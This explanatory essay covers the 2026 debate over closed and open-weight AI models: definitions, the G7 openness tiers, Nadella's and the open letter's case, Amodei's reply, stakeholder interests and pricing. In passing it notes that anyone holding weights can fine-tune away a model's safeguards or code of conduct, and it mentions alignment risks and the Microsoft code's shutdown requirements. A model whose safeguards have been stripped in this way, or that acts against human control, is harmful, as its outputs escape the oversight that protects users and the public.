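# Pairing closed and open-weight models to spread the benefits of advanced AI

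## Closed, open-weight and open-source models

An AI developer can make a model available to the public in two main ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and sell access through an app or a paid interface, which makes it a closed model. Or it can publish the file that holds the model for anyone to download, run and change, which makes it an open-weight model. In 2026 Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and a coalition of more than 270 organisations argued that advanced AI should come from many developers, with both closed and open-weight models, so that a few companies do not capture its benefits. Nadella calls such an economy a "frontier ecosystem". Opponents of releasing the most capable models reply that nobody can take back a published file. To understand either argument, readers need to know what a developer hands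 over when it "opens" a model, which everyday terms leave unclear.

### What weights are, and what their holder can do

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A training program repeatedly shows the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In the breakdown used by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, a working model needs an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use the weights) and code to run those calculations, as well as the weights themselves.

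Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file is about 1.1 terabytes, so the freedom to download it is most useful to organisations that own or rent powerful hardware. Other models are small enough to fit on a phone and work without a signal. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, describes farmers in East Africa who use one to get a diagnosis by pointing a phone at a cassava leaf.

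Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on a private machine, without sending documents or questions to anyone else. They can alter the model or keep it as it is. The version they download today will behave the same way in ten years, whatever happens to the company that made it. A customer of a closed model isn't entitled to any of this. The vendor can see what the customer sends, change or retire the model, and close the account.

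In return for depending on the vendor, the customer gets new versions without any work, and the vendor runs the hardware and maintains the safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use). A bank with confidential files may see the monitoring as a drawback, while anyone worried about what strangers might do with the model may see it as a benefit. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without the vendor's monitoring, and can also weaken or switch off the safeguards that came with it.

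Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. Amazon, for example, rents out Ergo on Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, alongside models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A Bedrock customer depends on Amazon much as a customer of a closed model depends on its maker, but because the same weights are available elsewhere, the customer can move to another host or run the model in-house.

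Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. A hospital might, for example, fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters. Vendors of closed models sometimes offer fine-tuning through their interface, on their terms, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it without going through the vendor. Fine-tuning is widespread. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, counts more than 170,000 derivative models built on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

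Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model so that the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. It requires a large number of the teacher's answers but not its weights, so a closed model can also be a teacher, with or without its developer's consent.

### The range between closed and open

The idea that release is a range of choices dates, in its current form, to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). In it, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face arranged the systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 on a gradient with six levels.

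The most closed systems, such as DeepMind's language model Gopher, are available only to their developer. Staged release is the next step towards openness. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and studied the risks between releases. Hosted access lets people use a model through a website or chat program, as with ChatGPT. Access through an application programming interface (API) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. This permits more research and sometimes fine-tuning, while the developer can still track users and limit their usage. Downloadable models are more open still, and fully open systems go furthest because their makers also publish the training data, code and documentation. Solaiman's examples of fully open systems include BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built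 in public.

Staged release is a little out of place in this list because it is a timetable, while the other levels are kinds of access. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages and ended up downloadable. Developers cannot always keep to the timetable. Stability AI first hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

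A developer can also limit access to selected users at any level short of full openness. Solaiman considered this workable for hosted systems, where the developer can revoke access, but unreliable for downloads, because a recipient can pass the file on. She still thought restricting downloads had some value as a barrier.

Her gradient is useful mainly because it shows the trade-offs in releasing a model. More openness makes outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control, while less openness leaves more of the decisions with the few organisations that have the data and computing power to build such systems. She also found that, after GPT-2, developers tended to keep their larger models closed, and that the open ones mostly had fewer than six billion parameters (for most purposes, the same thing as weights). That pattern no longer holds, since Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters.

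Governments have now drawn finer lines at the open end. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, approved a non-binding vocabulary with four tiers:

| Tier | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| Weights available | Weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use |
| Open weights | The same, under an open-source licence |
| Open source | Also the training code, and the training data unless sharing is legally or technically impossible |
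| Open source with open data | All of this, with the full training data |

People usually call both of the first two tiers "open-weight". The tiers differ in their licences, which can matter a good deal to a company that wants to build a product. Amazon (2026) calls Ergo "a fully open-weights model", but Ergo's licence is subject to an acceptable use policy, which on a strict reading of the G7 text would put it in the "weights available" tier. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published GLM-5.3 in September 2026 under a licence written for that model. Another lab, IFM, released K2-Horizon the same day under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, lists the two side by side, and they can be distinguished there only by the licence line.

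### Why most "open" models are not open source

Journalists and executives often say "open source" when they mean that the weights are public. For example, *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026) reports on such a release under a headline about Meta's chief executive doubling down on open source. The Open Source Initiative gave the phrase a stricter meaning in 2024, in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition.

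The definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To exercise these freedoms with ordinary software, a person needs the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. For a model, the initiative requires the developer to publish the weights and the complete code used to train and run it, including the code that filtered the data. The developer must also provide "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This includes where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get any of it that is public or for sale.

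The developer need not publish data it has no right to share, but it must describe that data completely. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the G7 text, notes that the ministers were somewhat stricter, allowing developers to withhold data only where publishing it is legally or technically impossible.

Almost no prominent model meets the initiative's AI definition. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the definition asks for. Beside the comparison, Mozilla mistakenly printed the ten criteria of the initiative's older software definition, which don't cover training data, but the finding still holds because the AI definition clearly does. The software-industry analysts RedMonk independently reached a similar result in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), which sorted 68 models by licence and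 contents. They classed 28 as closed, 20 as "open weights" and 20 as "weights available", and placed none in the two open-source tiers. RedMonk considered DeepSeek the closest because it had published some of its training code, though not the full pipeline.

An open-source licence alone does not make a model open source. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report carry a licence that the initiative approves. The licence covers what the developer published, but not the data description that the developer withheld.

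Solaiman lists several reasons developers withhold training data: intellectual property, privacy, the consent of the people in the data, competition and fear of misuse. Even a company willing to publish its datasets would find it hard, because they are large and the rights in them are complicated.

RedMonk names OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the EleutherAI collective, as fully open models, but adds that neither competes with the leading models. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models by how much their makers disclose, also lists Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative. The index contrasts OLMo with Meta's Llama, which Meta marketed as open source although little was open except the weights, "the most inscrutable component".

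A firm that wants to run a model on its own servers and adapt it a little needs only the weights. A researcher who wants to find out where a model picked up a bias, or to rebuild it without the bias, also needs the missing material, and no amount of fine-tuning makes up for its absence. Marcus argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that open-weight models enjoy the good reputation of open-source software but deliver few of its advantages. That criticism seems too harsh for the firm's purposes and about right for the researcher's.

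The definition is under discussion. A post on the initiative's forum, *An explanation of why there is no “degree of open”*, defends the older view that a system either grants the freedoms or does not. The G7 ministers call openness a spectrum, and RedMonk expects "open weights" to become the working term because no competitive model meets the stricter definition. On 21 October 2026, the initiative held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future.

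### The frontier, and who publishes weights in late 2026

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing, when better models are released. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that three new models entered the overall ranking of Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, and that one of them entered in third place.

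Amazon reports that Ergo, an open model, solved 65.4% of tasks on the company's in-house software-engineering test. Ergo beat two closed models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 (55.3%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8%), but fell well short of their successors, GPT-6 Astra (80.8%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3%). Amazon built the test and sells the model, so the exact margins deserve some caution. Mozilla estimates that open models usually trail closed ones by about four months.

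The frontier also varies by task. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Amazon's table lists the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at 77.9% and the closed Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2%. On a test of scientific work at the command line, Kimi scores 35.7% and Claude scores 70.2%.

At the start of December 2026 the leading developers divided roughly as follows.

| Developer | Country | Recent model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
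| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Public |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Public |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Public |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-27B | Public |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6 | Public |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | Public |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Public |
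| Meta | US | Muse Glimmer | Public |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | Public |

The table classifies individual models, and the same company can have both closed and open-weight ones. Google keeps Gemini closed but publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss, in 2025. Meta returned to open weights only in August 2026, with Muse Glimmer.

Chinese laboratories publish most of the largest open models. Their largest release each month from January to July 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those seven months, no original American release reached 130 billion, according to a Hugging Face report that 华尔街见闻 summarised in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). The exceptions were Nemotron 3 Ultra, from Nvidia, and Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Amazon presented Ergo partly as an answer to this imbalance.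 It said its customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider, Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*.

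## What the proposals say, and Anthropic's answer

Nadella argued for a frontier ecosystem in an essay posted on X on 14 June 2026, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia and 23 other organisations made a related argument to American policymakers in an open letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter three days later, and Nadella returned to the subject in September. The four texts have more in common than the press coverage suggested. They differ mainly on the most capable models and what a developer should have to show before publishing one.

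### Nadella's essay and his September post

Nadella's first worry is that general-purpose AI models can absorb ordinary companies' expertise and sell it back to the market, as IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future* summarises the argument. An insurer's knowledge of how to price an odd risk, or a shipping firm's knowledge of which ports will be slow in March, would then be for sale to its rivals and no longer set it apart. If this happened in every sector, companies would be handing their value to "a few models that eat everything they see".

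He compares this with the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing hollowed out industrial economies, and warns that "the political economy will simply not tolerate" a repeat, so he calls a frontier without an ecosystem unstable. The comparison is better evidence for the damage than for the instability, because outsourcing went on for decades while industrial towns declined. Political resistance may therefore come too late to protect the companies he has in mind.

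Nadella proposes that every company build up two kinds of capital. Human capital is the judgement, relationships and pattern recognition of its staff. Token capital is the AI capability that the company owns and controls. He expects human capital to become more valuable as AI improves, because people set the goals and connect ideas from different fields.

A company builds token capital through what Nadella calls a learning loop. It uses an AI system in its own work, checks the results against its own private tests, and uses its data and feedback to improve the system. Nadella also calls this a "hill climbing machine", after a computing method that keeps any small change that improves a score. The company has to keep what it learns, so that it can replace the underlying general-purpose model without losing that expertise.

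A company could build much of this around a rented closed model, provided it kept the data and the tests in its own hands. Nadella tied the idea more firmly to open models in a post on X on 13 September. He wrote that every organisation should be able to embed its knowledge in models and weights that it controls, The Free Press Journal reported, and that spreading the benefits of AI "across countries, communities, and companies" requires an ecosystem in which closed and open-source models both thrive. (By "open-source" he presumably means open-weight.)

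The September post responded to an essay in which Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right, meaning to make AI systems behave as people intend. He also supported embedded evaluators, independent safety testers who, according to Business Today, would have permanent, employee-level access to AI companies' systems. But he insisted that the process "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and must involve many countries and fields, including academia. These aims conflict somewhat, since a slowdown becomes harder to agree on as more parties are involved.

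Nadella then made three commitments on Microsoft's behalf. The company would offer broad access and choice at every layer of AI technology, let business customers control their own learning loops and models, and hold the models it builds itself, sold under the name MAI, to a published code of conduct.

### Microsoft's Code of Conduct

Microsoft released a draft of the code the next day. It is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). In an interview with Reuters, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (The Indian Express, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*).

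The code takes precedence over the policies of the operator (the organisation that deploys the model), which in turn take precedence over the wishes of the user. Operators and users can customise a model's behaviour, but they cannot change two sets of rules (Help Net Security, *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models*, 2026). The "Absolute Constraints" forbid help with, among other things, weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyberoperations, child sexual abuse material and mass surveillance of civilians. The "Human Control Requirements" oblige a model to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down, and to stay within the scope that people have authorised. Models may still do authorised defensive security work, such as analysing malware or looking for vulnerabilities.

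Microsoft opened the draft to public comment for six weeks, a period that should have ended in late October. It asked, for example, whether "human flourishing" is concrete enough to test a model against, and how the rules should work when many AI agents act together. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reported that the company plans to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it from 2027. Microsoft had not trained any of its models on the code when it released the draft.

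Even in its final form, the code will cover only a small part of the ecosystem Nadella describes, because it applies to Microsoft's own models and not to the other developers' models that Microsoft's customers can choose. Its ranking of instructions also depends on someone keeping control of the model. If Microsoft published the weights of a model trained on the code, anyone who downloaded them could fine-tune the model to ignore it.

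### The open letter and its signatories

The July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared while officials in Washington were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft shepherded the letter, according to Willison (2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Huang brought it wide attention by sharing it in his first ever post on X, adding, "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*).

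The letter's list of signatories grew more than tenfold in ten days. The launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported, although both sell mostly closed models. Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026) reported 50 signatories that Monday, with Amazon still missing. Willison counted 235 a week later, including Amazon. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 as of 3 August, and Microsoft has since closed the list.

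| Date in 2026 | Signatories | Names on the list by then |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla |
| 27 July | 50 | OpenAI, Google, AMD, Cisco |
| 2 August | 235 | Amazon |
| 3 August | More than 270 | SpaceX, Siemens, SAP |

Anthropic is the only leading American developer that did not sign. None of the large Chinese developers of open models signed either, which is unsurprising for a letter about American leadership. The signatories never mention China, even though it leads in large open models. Lichtenberg notes that Xi Jinping had claimed the same commitment to openness for China a week earlier, in a speech in Shanghai.

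### The letter's arguments

The signatories begin with the 1980s, when the pioneers of open source challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Software from that movement now supports most of the internet, and the American military and federal agencies rely on it. The signatories think the United States faces a similar choice with AI. They say leadership will depend on whether AI spreads into every sector, from factories to farms, rather than on a single frontier model.

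On access, the signatories first argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. An organisation can keep frontier-scale models for the hardest problems and use smaller, specialised ones for the rest. A hospital, for example, might sort appointment letters with a small model on its own server and rent a frontier model for research. The signatories believe AI will be affordable across billions of everyday tasks only if organisations choose models this way.

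They then argue that open weights strengthen competition and so keep the gains from AI widely shared. When many organisations can run and adapt the same weights, they say, cloud providers, chipmakers and application developers have to compete for business, as well as the companies that train models.

The argument about customer control is close to Nadella's. Organisations that invest in AI want assurance that they won't be locked in to one provider or lose the knowledge they build up. The signatories say that holding the weights gives organisations that assurance and lets them own the value they create, including specialised capabilities and "self-improving models".

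None of these arguments depends on open models being the best available. A model some months behind the frontier could still sort the hospital's letters, put pressure on prices and let a customer stop depending on its vendor. Huang, however, calls for frontier open models. The difference matters because the strongest objections to open weights concern the most capable models, and someone who shares those objections can still welcome cheaper, less powerful open models.

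The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers can't control weights after releasing them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The signatories still reject prohibition, for two reasons.

One argument concerns defence. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders of computer systems need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. Defenders would therefore benefit from open models, but attackers can download them too, and the signatories don't estimate which side gains more. They also don't consider whether defenders could get what they need through trusted access, where a developer gives vetted security teams closed-model capabilities that the public doesn't get.

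The other reason is that outside researchers can examine an open-weight model's behaviour, look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. A closed model can fail in ways that nobody outside the company detects. Attackers can also breach closed models, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories cite open-source software as proof that transparency can be more secure than secrecy.

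The comparison between open-weight models and open-source software is weaker than it looks. Programmers can read source code and see why a program fails, while weights are numbers that reveal very little on inspection, and most developers withhold the training data that might explain them. A fix to open-source software protects the users who install it, but someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can keep the old version after a safer one is released. The signatories seem to recognize that their case is less certain here, because they say only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

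The signatories' requests to policymakers are fairly modest. They ask the government to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to keep "the frontier plural" by avoiding premature restrictions on open models. The letter doesn't define "premature", although the signatories prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for harms that society can absorb and correct, but it is much less reassuring to anyone who thinks the first demonstrated harm could be a catastrophe.

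The final request is that policymakers not confuse distillation with theft. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique in a long tradition of learning from existing technology. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern and would address them with targeted legal and commercial rules, but they don't say what would make an effort unlawful. Willison found this the only surprising passage in the letter. At the time, the White House was accusing Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, of distilling an American model. Moonshot denied it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

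### Amodei's answer

In a reply published by Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Some people had accused it of wanting one to protect its business. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

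He gives two fears as reasons for his position. The greater one is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the model's weights. The most dangerous model might be one that it trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

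His lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights can be riskier than closed ones in this respect, wherever they come from, because developers can't easily apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. But he sees no benefit in forbidding American businesses to use them, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers he worries about.

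He proposes three measures in place of a ban:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips of its own to build more powerful models than America's without them.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so he sees it as a way for Chinese developers to make up for a shortage of chips. He believes it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.
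- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He adds that the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to some of this because it, too, has reason to fear AI-assisted biological weapons.

Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also agrees that targeted legal and commercial rules are the right response to distillation. He rejects what he takes to be its claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as his example.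 "Necessarily" is his word, and the signatories' claims were more careful. But his objection still applies to their conclusion, because the benefits they list for defenders justify releasing a very capable model only if those benefits outweigh what attackers gain.

The two sides' stated positions are close. Both oppose a general ban and favour rigorous evaluation, but they differ on the burden of proof. The signatories would wait for demonstrated harm before restricting open models, while Amodei would make the developer of any very capable model test it first.

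Amodei's proposal might be harder on open models, even though it treats them the same as closed ones. Suppose a test shows that a model can help someone plan a serious cyberattack. The developer of a closed model can still release it, with added monitoring and blocks on suspicious accounts. A developer that publishes the weights can't use those safeguards. Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. If failure meant no release, his tests would in practice prohibit open weights above some level of capability, unless developers found safeguards that still work after the weights are downloaded. He mentions one line of research toward this, which Anthropic did with the company AE Studio, on training models in separable modules.

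His measure against distillation could also affect open models more than he implies. If Chinese developers stay close to the frontier partly by distilling American models, stopping them would leave the world's strongest open-weight models further behind. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), advocates of open models also fear that treating distillation as theft of intellectual property could lead to restrictions even on models built independently.

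### Open models for research

Nadella and most of the letter's signatories run companies, and their arguments are mostly about customers. Universities and non-profits also want more open models, for somewhat different reasons.

The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) made its appeal in August 2025, almost a year before the letter. Its supporters include the head of Hugging Face, several Stanford and Berkeley professors, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. They argue that AI research depends on open models, and that America built its lead by sharing such work. Their main example is the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which Google invented and published. They say closed laboratories now spend most of their effort on training their next model, while outside researchers can pursue ideas that may take ten years to produce results.

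The ATOM Project reports that the leading American and Chinese open models had each reached about 300 million downloads by August 2025, with the Chinese total growing faster. Models derived from Alibaba's Qwen made up more than 40% of new language models on Hugging Face each month, while the share derived from Meta's Llama had fallen from nearly 50% to 15%. These figures predate the 2026 releases from Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, so they are a better guide to the problem the project set out to solve than to its present state.

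The project asks for fully open models, including their training data. Much of the research on a popular training method, which rewards a model for answers that a computer can check, used Qwen models. If the method improves a model's math score, researchers who haven't seen the model's training data can't be sure whether it learned to reason better or had already been trained on similar problems.

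The project's supporters estimate that the United States needs several laboratories, each with at least 10,000 leading-edge chips. They warn against dividing the money among many small projects, because none would have enough computing power to build a leading model. So even they expect only a few organisations to train the best open models, though thousands can adapt them.

The Open Source Initiative joined a similar appeal on 15 September 2026, when it issued a statement with the Open Forum for AI calling for more American open models. The forum is a group of universities and non-profits led by Carnegie Mellon University. Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) cites competition through local control and lower costs, much as the July letter does, but the group puts more weight on who should build the models. It wants investment and collaboration that bring together universities,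 government and industry, including partners without a technical background. The forum's stated aim is human-centred, transparent and ethical AI, and American market leadership is at most a means to that.

### What each side stands to gain

Almost everyone who has taken a position would profit from getting their way. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, examines several signatories' motives and concludes that some of their concern is probably genuine, but that they all have a business interest in preventing a ban.

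Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains customers when more people have more models to run. It also has reason to want new customers because two of its big ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to depend on it less, partly by developing their own chips. Amodei's proposal to keep powerful chips out of China would close a market to Nvidia.

Microsoft is OpenAI's biggest financial backer, and IBTimes UK reports that Microsoft was expected to spend about $190 billion in 2026 on data centres and other infrastructure. It can earn money from that infrastructure whichever models its customers run. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* argues that Microsoft has realised it is better placed to coordinate many models on Azure, its cloud service, than to resell OpenAI's. Nadella's warning about a few models taking all the value therefore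 comes from a company that would profit if the value went to cloud providers.

Companies that build products on other developers' models want to pay less for them. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he said everyone in the field would welcome.

OpenAI's interests are more mixed. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, yet OpenAI signed the letter within days. OpenAI sells closed models, so it would gain from restrictions on free rivals. But Forlini suggests it may also fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

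Anthropic sells closed models, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that the closed-model leaders would each gain if Washington blocked Chinese developers such as Moonshot. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies, but says this has never been his goal. His three measures would also help Anthropic to some degree, by slowing Chinese rivals and protecting the outputs of its models. They would burden Anthropic as well, because the mandatory tests would apply to it too. Government intervention has already hurt the company. In June, Forlini writes, the administration effectively forced its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market over security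 concerns.

Researchers have interests too, since the ATOM Project's plan would pay for the models and computing power that its academic supporters need. These interests are a good reason to judge everyone's arguments by independent evidence, but they don't make any of the arguments wrong.

### The shared argument as five premises

Nadella, Huang and the letter's signatories all argue for a mix of closed and open-weight models from many developers, and their shared case depends on five premises. Amodei largely accepts the premises about access and control but doubts the one about safety. A reader who takes the same view could favour open models in general and still want the most capable ones to stay closed.

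1. Open-weight models lower the price of AI and bring it to people and organisations that closed models alone would not reach. Falling prices are not enough to prove this, because prices might have fallen anyway through competition between closed models.
2. Organisations that hold a model's weights can keep control of their data and of what they learn, and can change models without losing what they have built. The premise is weaker if few organisations have the hardware and skill to do this, or if vendors of closed models offer nearly the same protection by contract.
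3. Open-weight models can stay close to the frontier, and someone will keep paying to train them. This is doubtful if they keep up mainly by distilling closed models, or if their developers can't earn enough to continue.
4. A larger number of capable developers disperses economic and political power. It might instead shift that power to the owners of chips and data centres, or make dangerous competition harder to restrain.
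5. Publishing the weights of highly capable models prevents at least as much harm as it causes, even though nobody can take them back. This depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers, and on how much a release adds to what attackers could already do.

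## How open models lower prices and widen access

The first of the five premises concerns price and access. The evidence is strong that open models are cheap, weaker on whether they force down the prices of closed models, and weakest on who benefits.

### How public weights push prices down

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. In 2025 customers could get OpenAI's GPT-5 only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all five charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. By contrast, sixteen companies sold access to the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 and competed on price and speed (Nagle and Yue, 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*).

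A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the price, because any company with enough chips can host the model and charge for it, if the licence allows. A host has no training costs to recover, so it only has to cover its chips, electricity and staff. Because every host sells the same model, customers lose little by moving to a cheaper one, and hosts undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of computing. They can't charge less than that for long, so the price of chips limits how far any of them can cut.

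Closed developers then have to compete with the hosts' price. A customer who gets decent results from an open model will pay more for a closed one only if the improvement is worth the extra money.

Suppose an open model costs $1 a task and succeeds 90% of the time, a closed model succeeds 96% of the time, and each failure costs $10 to repair. Repairs add an average of $1 a task to the open model's cost, for a total of $2, but only 40 cents to the closed model's. The closed model's developer can therefore charge up to $1.60 a task before the open model becomes cheaper overall. If each failure costs $100 to repair, the totals are $11 for the open model and $4 plus the developer's price for the closed one, so the developer can charge up to $7.

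The general rule is:

ceiling = open model's price + (closed success rate − open success rate) × cost of a failure

| Cost of a failure | Real cost per task with the open model | Most the closed model can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.10 | $1.06 |
| $10 | $2 | $1.60 |
| $100 | $11 | $7 |
| $1,000 | $101 | $61 |

Open models hold prices down most for tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as sorting messages or drafting text that someone will check anyway. A closed developer can charge far more than the cost of computing for work such as changing a bank's payment software, because mistakes there are costly and even a small lead in reliability is worth a lot.

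If hosts cut the open model's price to 50 cents, the ceiling would fall by 50 cents in every row, which is almost a third of $1.60 but only 7% of $7. If the open model instead improved from 90% to 93%, the ceiling for the $100 failure would drop from $7 to $4. So cheap hosting matters most for routine work, while the performance gap between open and closed models matters more for high-stakes work.

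The example leaves out rival closed models. If a second closed developer offered the same 96% success rate for $1.20, the first could not charge $1.60, whatever the open model cost. The example also assumes customers notice failures and know both success rates, which is often untrue.

### What customers chose in 2025

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of closed and open models. It handled just under 1% of the market for this kind of access. They combined its daily prices and token counts from May to September 2025 with the models' scores on public tests.

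Open models processed about 20% of the tokens and earned about 4% of the revenue. On average, a million tokens cost $0.23 on an open model and $1.86 on a closed one. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the open models people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones.

Customers who paid the higher price weren't necessarily choosing badly. In the invented example, a lead of six percentage points justified a price seven times higher when a failure cost $100. It is harder to explain why many customers paid more for closed models that did worse on the tests. Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in science (75% to 67%) and coding (52% to 46%), and it cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 still got far more use. After adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models got 63% to 88% less use than comparable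 closed ones, although the difference was not statistically significant in every version of their analysis.

A simulation estimated how much customers would save by switching to open models. For each week of the summer, it moved all use of a closed model to a cheaper, higher-scoring open alternative wherever one existed. This cut customers' bills by about 70%. Scaled up to the whole market, the estimated saving was $24.8 billion for 2025, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion under other assumptions. A reverse comparison estimated that users of open models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more for the cheapest closed models that were at least as good.

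The $24.8 billion estimate is probably too high. The simulation measures quality only by test scores, but customers may also care about reliability, having an established company to hold liable, or the work of adapting their software to a new model. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that some customers could have saved money by moving to newer closed models instead. But misinformation seems to explain part of the gap. They met organisations that believed an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign operatives could intercept questions to a foreign-trained model even when it ran locally.

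The smaller figure is probably too low, because it holds the prices of closed models constant. If open models disappeared, the developers of closed models could charge more.

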